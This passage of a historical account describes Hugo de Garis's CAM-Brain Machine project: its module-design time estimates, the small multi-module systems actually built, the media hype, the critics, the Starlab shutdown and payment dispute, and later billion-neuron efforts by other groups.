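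Despite these objections, McLennan was optimistic. He called the CBM "a monumental achievement" that would be useful for evolving smaller networks even if a 32,000-module brain proved impossible to design. He also praised the group for combining cellular automata, neural networks and genetic algorithms. De Garis and colleagues had conceded that their method offered "superior engineering, but inferior science", because nobody knew how the evolved circuits worked. McLennan thought this too pessimistic, since researchers could record every signal in a module and analyse the recordings by computer. He was inclined to give the group the benefit of the doubt because it had overcome serious obstacles before.

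Some of his optimism rested on a mistake. He wrote that the CBM had already produced successful modules, but those modules came from software simulations, and the machine was not yet in use.

### How long the design would take

In the text that Leitl posted, de Garis assumed that an engineer needs one hour to think up a module, evolve it and consider its place in the architecture. Five people could then make about 10,000 modules a year. De Garis and colleagues later assumed 30 minutes. For a team of five, the two estimates give these times:

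| Modules | Neurons | Years at one hour each | Years at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11.5 million | 1 | 0.5 |
| 32,768 | 37.7 million | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 64,640 | 74.5 million | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| 868,000 | 1 billion | 87 | 43 |

The lower estimate may have been too low even for the group. In 2001 de Garis and Korkin wrote that 16 people could design 64,000 modules in two years at 30 minutes each. At 2,000 working hours a year, the figure de Garis had used in 1997, 16 people would have an hour for each module in that time.

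If these estimates were right, a small team could plausibly have designed enough modules to fill the CBM. Designing enough for a billion neurons, at one hour per module, would have taken 87 people working from the start of 1997 to the end of 2001.

To save time, de Garis suggested using software to make the CBM automatically evolve the sheets of almost identical modules needed in some parts of a brain, such as a retina. But for five people to finish a billion-neuron brain in five years, about 94% of the modules would have to be near-copies. The estimates also leave out the time needed to replace modules that fail to evolve and redesign groups that do not work together. Nobody had connected enough modules to know how often this would happen.

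### The systems that people did connect

The documented multi-module systems are all small. LIZZY, the simulated lizard, predated the project and used a different kind of network. For the CBM, neither Buller and colleagues nor the account that Broderick reposted reports a brain assembled from evolved modules.

In *Robot Action Selection for Higher Behaviors with CAM-Brain Modules* (2001), Kim and Cho of Yonsei University in Seoul combined four behaviours in a simulation of Khepera, a small wheeled robot. They evolved two of them, avoiding obstacles and following light, as networks in a cellular automaton. The other two, going straight and recharging the battery, were ordinary programs. To make evolution easier, they started with a task that required only straight movement and then added turns.

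Kim and Cho connected the behaviours with a method devised by the computer scientist Pattie Maes. Each behaviour has an activation level, which depends on the robot's sensors, its goals and the other behaviours. At each step the robot chooses the behaviour with the highest level among those that suit its situation. For example, it can recharge only inside the charging area. In the test, the robot made 4,690 moves and recharged 13 times.

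This showed that evolved modules can take turns controlling a simulated robot if people design the method for choosing between them. Robokoneko needed much more than this, because the two evolved networks did not process each other's signals. Kim and Cho used the method because they found complex behaviours difficult to evolve directly. They later wrote in *A unified architecture for agent behaviors with selection of evolved neural network* (2006) that de Garis's group had tested its modules only on "very simple tasks" and had not shown them to be of much practical use.

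Three years after the billion-neuron brain was due, De Garis and Batty (2004) proposed "initial design specifications" in *MULTI-MOD* for PC software that would connect the modules of a 10,000-module brain and carry signals between them.

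## Press attention, the end of the project and later attempts

Journalists began covering the artificial brain well before there was a machine to run it. Wired published two pieces about de Garis in 1997, "The Architect of Man's Demise" in August and "The Brain Builder" in December. The titles match the two subjects he discussed with reporters, the project and his prediction that people would go to war late in the 21st century over whether to build "artilects", machines far more intelligent than humans. He developed the prediction in *The Artilect War* (2001). He thought he was "part of the problem" and felt obliged to warn the public.

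The second story, which ran in the Melbourne newspaper The Age in January 2000, made a research machine with one-bit neurons sound like the beginning of a superhuman mind. Colvin (2000), in *AI*, forwarded it to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. The reporter described the CBM's neurons as "similar in capability" to those in a human brain. De Garis forecast a successor with more than 10 billion neurons by about 2007, roughly at "the level of a village idiot", and one with 1,000 billion by about 2011. The reporter also mentioned a silicon brain "40 times smarter than your average man". This number probably comes from dividing 1,000 billion by 23 billion, the article's figure for the neurons in a man's cortex, which gives about 43. If so, somebody assumed that intelligence is proportional to the number of neurons.

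Television coverage was more dramatic than the press coverage. In June 2000 Bryan Moss, a member of the mailing list, came across a television film about de Garis. His post, *Hugo de Garis*, describes shots of the atomic bomb, human skulls and a ruined world, and de Garis next to his machine, agreeing that he was a sort of Frankenstein.

The trade press stayed closer to the engineering but did not always check the numbers. New Scientist and the BBC covered the machine in January 1999, and so did Bioprocess Online's *Robotic Brains Brewing At Academic, R&D Labs* (1999). That article correctly gave the planned capacity as 37.7 million neurons, updated 300 times a second, but later gave figures of a billion neurons by 2001 and "thousands" of updates a second. By September 1999 de Garis's web page had cut the maximum to 75 million neurons, yet the following January a trade column, Vision Systems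 Design's *2001* (2000), still gave a billion by 2001 as Genobyte's long-term aim.

De Garis had chosen a kitten to attract media attention, and he got it, although nobody had built the robot.

### The Guinness listing

The 2001 edition of the Guinness book listed the CBM as a record holder, but accounts differ on the title. The profile *Hugo de Garis* gives it as "World's Largest Artificial Brain", while *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself* gives "World's Most Complex Artificial Brain". The person who submitted the story to Slashdot in 1999 had expected the wording "most powerful".

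None of these titles accurately describes what existed. The record was in effect for the machine's capacity, since nobody had filled its memory with 74.5 million working neurons.

Guinness World Records later recognised Blue Brain, a project to simulate brain tissue on an IBM supercomputer. According to its entry, *Most advanced synthetic human brain*, the project joined a million artificial neurons in 2011, about a seventy-fifth of the CBM's capacity. The two counts measure different things, because Blue Brain's neurons were detailed models of biological cells that researchers had connected, while the CBM figure is a capacity.

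### What colleagues and online readers thought

"Many of my colleagues thought I was nuts," de Garis recalled in January 1999. When the project began, most neural networks had tens to hundreds of neurons, and de Garis and Korkin admitted that a billion "seemed ludicrous". De Garis told Berkeley Lab that his own laboratory was "a bit fringey", but he expected people to take the idea seriously once he could show them a machine. Some already did, including computing scientists at Berkeley Lab who had noticed him at a US Department of Energy meeting in April 1998. The lab hosted him nine months later.

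The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote the profile, probably in 2001. A colleague had asked him whether de Garis was "truly insane or not", and Goertzel answered, "Certainly not." He called the CBM a "huge boon to AI research" and thought it exposed the mainstream's lack of imagination. Goertzel was not a detached observer. He shared the ambition to build thinking machines, and his company Novamente later put de Garis on its advisory board.

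Goertzel's reservation was about fitness, because to evolve a module, an engineer has to specify exactly which outputs should follow from which inputs. That works for a timer or a line detector, but not for learning to deal with other minds, where no single response is correct. He expected that the CBM would need substantial changes before it could be part of a complete AI system. The objection also applies to the kitten, which has to respond to what people do when they play with it.

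De Garis was more modest with Goertzel than with The Age. He told Goertzel that real AI was "still many decades away" because nobody knew how the brain stores a memory or what an idea is. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast of a machine with the mind of a village idiot by 2007.

Kim and Cho published the most direct criticism from within de Garis's field, with their remark about "very simple tasks", but the project was long over by 2006.

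Readers of the technology site Slashdot raised several good objections while it was still running. Many of the comments from September 1999 are jokes about cats and killer robots. One reader compared Robokoneko with Aibo, the robot dog that Sony was already selling, and remarked that a virtual robot will always seem cool next to one that exists. Three others made more technical points:

- A former member of the MIT group behind the CAM-8 thought that simulating about 36 million neurons was entirely feasible on custom hardware. But he remembered that, when the two groups worked together, de Garis's system "just didn't work very well". An undergraduate who had worked in both groups found the ideas "kinda flaky".
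- A member of Carnegie Mellon's robot football team wrote that the group had evolved only "some primitive motions in a simulator", and that Rodney Brooks's group at MIT had done the same on a real robot years before. He added that Sony had needed about two years to make a four-legged robot walk in the real world after it walked in a simulator.
- A third reader expected the breakthrough to come when somebody worked out the architecture of a brain, and not when Moore's law supplied enough neurons.

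The commenters used nicknames, so their backgrounds cannot be confirmed. The second wrongly guessed that the CBM trained one big network by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting weights, but his point about Sony is still useful. At Sony's pace, a kitten that could walk only in a simulator in March 1999 would not have walked across a floor until about 2001, even with a finished body and a working brain.

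On the Extropians list, the Australian science-fiction writer Damien Broderick kept checking whether de Garis was on schedule. Broderick was hopeful in 1997, but in August 2002 he began a post by asking "Is he a dud?" and complained about "that damned receding Spike". "Spike" was his term for the moment when technology starts to change faster than anyone can predict.

### Starlab and the shutdown

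De Garis left ATR in February 2000, two months after research on the CBM began. He left out of frustration with Japanese society, when the brain was "only half done", as Goertzel put it. He did not leave over money; one of the Slashdot readers had attended a seminar where de Garis said he stayed in Japan only because the funding was good.

His new employer, Starlab, was a private laboratory in Brussels for long-term research. Its funding came largely from outside investors, and CNET wrote that the lab "wants to turn robot kitties and talking jackets into cash".

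De Garis wrote the main account of what happened next, which Broderick reposted in 2002. He was not a neutral source, since he had put $100,000 of his own money into Starlab, was no longer on speaking terms with the "hardware colleague" who had designed the CBM, and blamed that colleague and Starlab's chief executive jointly for the machine's end. He also wrote that he had not been "fully functional" at the time because his wife had died in January 2000.

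According to de Garis, Starlab bought a CBM for half a million dollars early in 2000 and received it that summer. (Goertzel gives the price as $400,000.) The building had too little air conditioning, and the power often failed when somebody switched the machine on. These problems ended when Starlab moved to a larger building. De Garis dates the move to November 2001, but Starlab had closed by then, so he must mean 2000.

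By then, de Garis believed, the chief executive had decided that the machine was a dud. Starlab did not pay the full price. The hardware colleague sent a threatening email and later switched the machine off from the United States, through the internet connection he used to update its firmware. De Garis did not press the chief executive to pay, because he was afraid for his own investment.

In mid-2001 Starlab seemed about to get a loan that would have covered the debt. De Garis left for his summer conferences expecting the CBM to be running when he returned, but in June the laboratory went bankrupt. He had seen the machine run for about a month. If that month began after the move, it was switched off around the end of 2000, and he had no working CBM for roughly the six months before the bankruptcy.

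Other evidence supports the financial part of this account. Starlab lost crucial investors when the dot-com bubble burst. Goertzel, writing before the bankruptcy, reported "serious funding problems" and said that Starlab paid de Garis's salary but did not give the brain project the support it needed. The dispute itself is harder to judge without the other side's account, though Genobyte's position is easy to understand. It had negotiated a licence to build and sell the machines from ATR, which owned the intellectual property. An unpaid balance on a half-million-dollar machine would have been a serious problem for such a small company.

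ATR could not rescue the project because its Human Information Processing laboratories, where de Garis had worked, had closed on 28 February 2001. The project had therefore lost both its host institutions within about four months. Genobyte had built four CBMs. In 2002 the hardware colleague had one of them. Another was in Japan and two were in Europe, and de Garis supposed that those three were "gathering dust".

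De Garis was sure that money and personalities had ended the project, and wrote that an artificial brain "could have happened in 2001/2002". The dates are optimistic even for a brain that filled the CBM. He and Korkin had estimated that the work would take 16 people two years, so a team of that size, starting when the machine first ran properly in Brussels, would have finished at the end of 2002.

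The CBM also depended on a chip family that Xilinx stopped making, the XC6200. These chips could accept random data without damage and could change a small part of a circuit without reloading the rest. De Garis and Korkin found the replacement, Virtex, less suitable because it could not change circuits in such small pieces. Goertzel wrote that Genobyte could build only a few more machines to the same design, though it could probably adapt the design to other parts if more customers appeared. Even if Starlab had paid its bills and kept its CBM working, later machines would therefore have needed a new design. The payment dispute also cannot explain why the project fell short of a billion neurons, because de Garis had cut the target to 75 million before Starlab bought its CBM.

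### CBM-2, Utah and China

Before he left Japan, de Garis wrote in Times Higher Education's *Cutting edge* (1999) that plans were "afoot" for a second machine, the CBM-2. He said it could handle a billion neurons but gave no date for it.

Staff would have been as hard to find as the hardware. De Garis and Korkin estimated that a brain of a million modules, or just over a billion neurons, would take roughly 250 engineers. Starlab employed about 130 people at its largest. By the same estimate, the 10 billion neurons de Garis had promised The Age for 2007 would have taken about 2,200 engineers. De Garis and Korkin thought that if the first brain succeeded, national organisations modelled on NASA might take on such work within five to ten years. In summer 2002 de Garis was still looking for money for a second-generation machine.

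By then de Garis was an associate professor at Utah State University, where he had held an adjunct post since at least 1999. He and his assistants learned to program the chips themselves so that no outside engineer could again "kill a decade's work" by switching off a machine.

They also turned to quantum computing. De Garis wrote that his group had found quantum algorithms that measure the fitness of every possible chromosome at once, and that this would make evolution unnecessary. This overlooks the fact that a measurement returns only one candidate, even though a quantum computer can process them all together. A good candidate is no likelier to be returned than a bad one unless the algorithm first raises its probability. For an unstructured search, the best possible method reduces 2ᴺ trials to about the square root of that number. With the CBM's 91,008-bit chromosome, about 2⁴⁵⁵⁰⁴ trials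 would remain, far more than any computer could run. During his Utah years, the group produced these algorithms and the MULTI-MOD specifications, but did not build an artificial brain.

He moved to China in 2006 and taught at Wuhan and Xiamen universities. In 2008 he won a four-year grant to build the country's first artificial brain. The grant was 3 million yuan, about $436,000, which was less than Starlab's price for a single CBM. In a paper also called *The Artilect War*, he gave his title as director of the "China-Brain Project" at Xiamen. He planned to use about 15,000 modules, and later 10,000 to 50,000, roughly a return to the 10,000 he had first planned for Robokoneko.

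De Garis retired in late 2010, before the four years were up. That November he published a 400-page book on the method, *Artificial Brains*.

### A billion neurons and a walking robot

Other groups later reached a billion artificial neurons, first in simulation and then in special hardware. In 2009 IBM researchers simulated 1.6 billion neurons on a supercomputer and compared the model to a cat's cortex. The simulation ran far slower than real time, so it could not have controlled a cat. In 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a machine built from special hardware with 1.15 billion artificial neurons, and in 2025 Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, with more than 2 billion.

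Walking turned out to need very few neurons. In 2019 researchers at ETH Zurich trained a neural network in simulation and then used it to control ANYmal, a real four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. The network had two layers between its inputs and outputs, with 256 and 128 neurons. The total of 384 is a third of what one CBM module could hold, though this comparison slightly understates the network's capacity, because its neurons exchange finely graded signals and those of the CBM exchange only single bits.

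The Zurich group also worked on moving from the simulator to a real robot, a stage the ATR group never reached. They recorded how the robot's motors responded to commands, trained a second network to imitate those responses, and added that network to the simulator.
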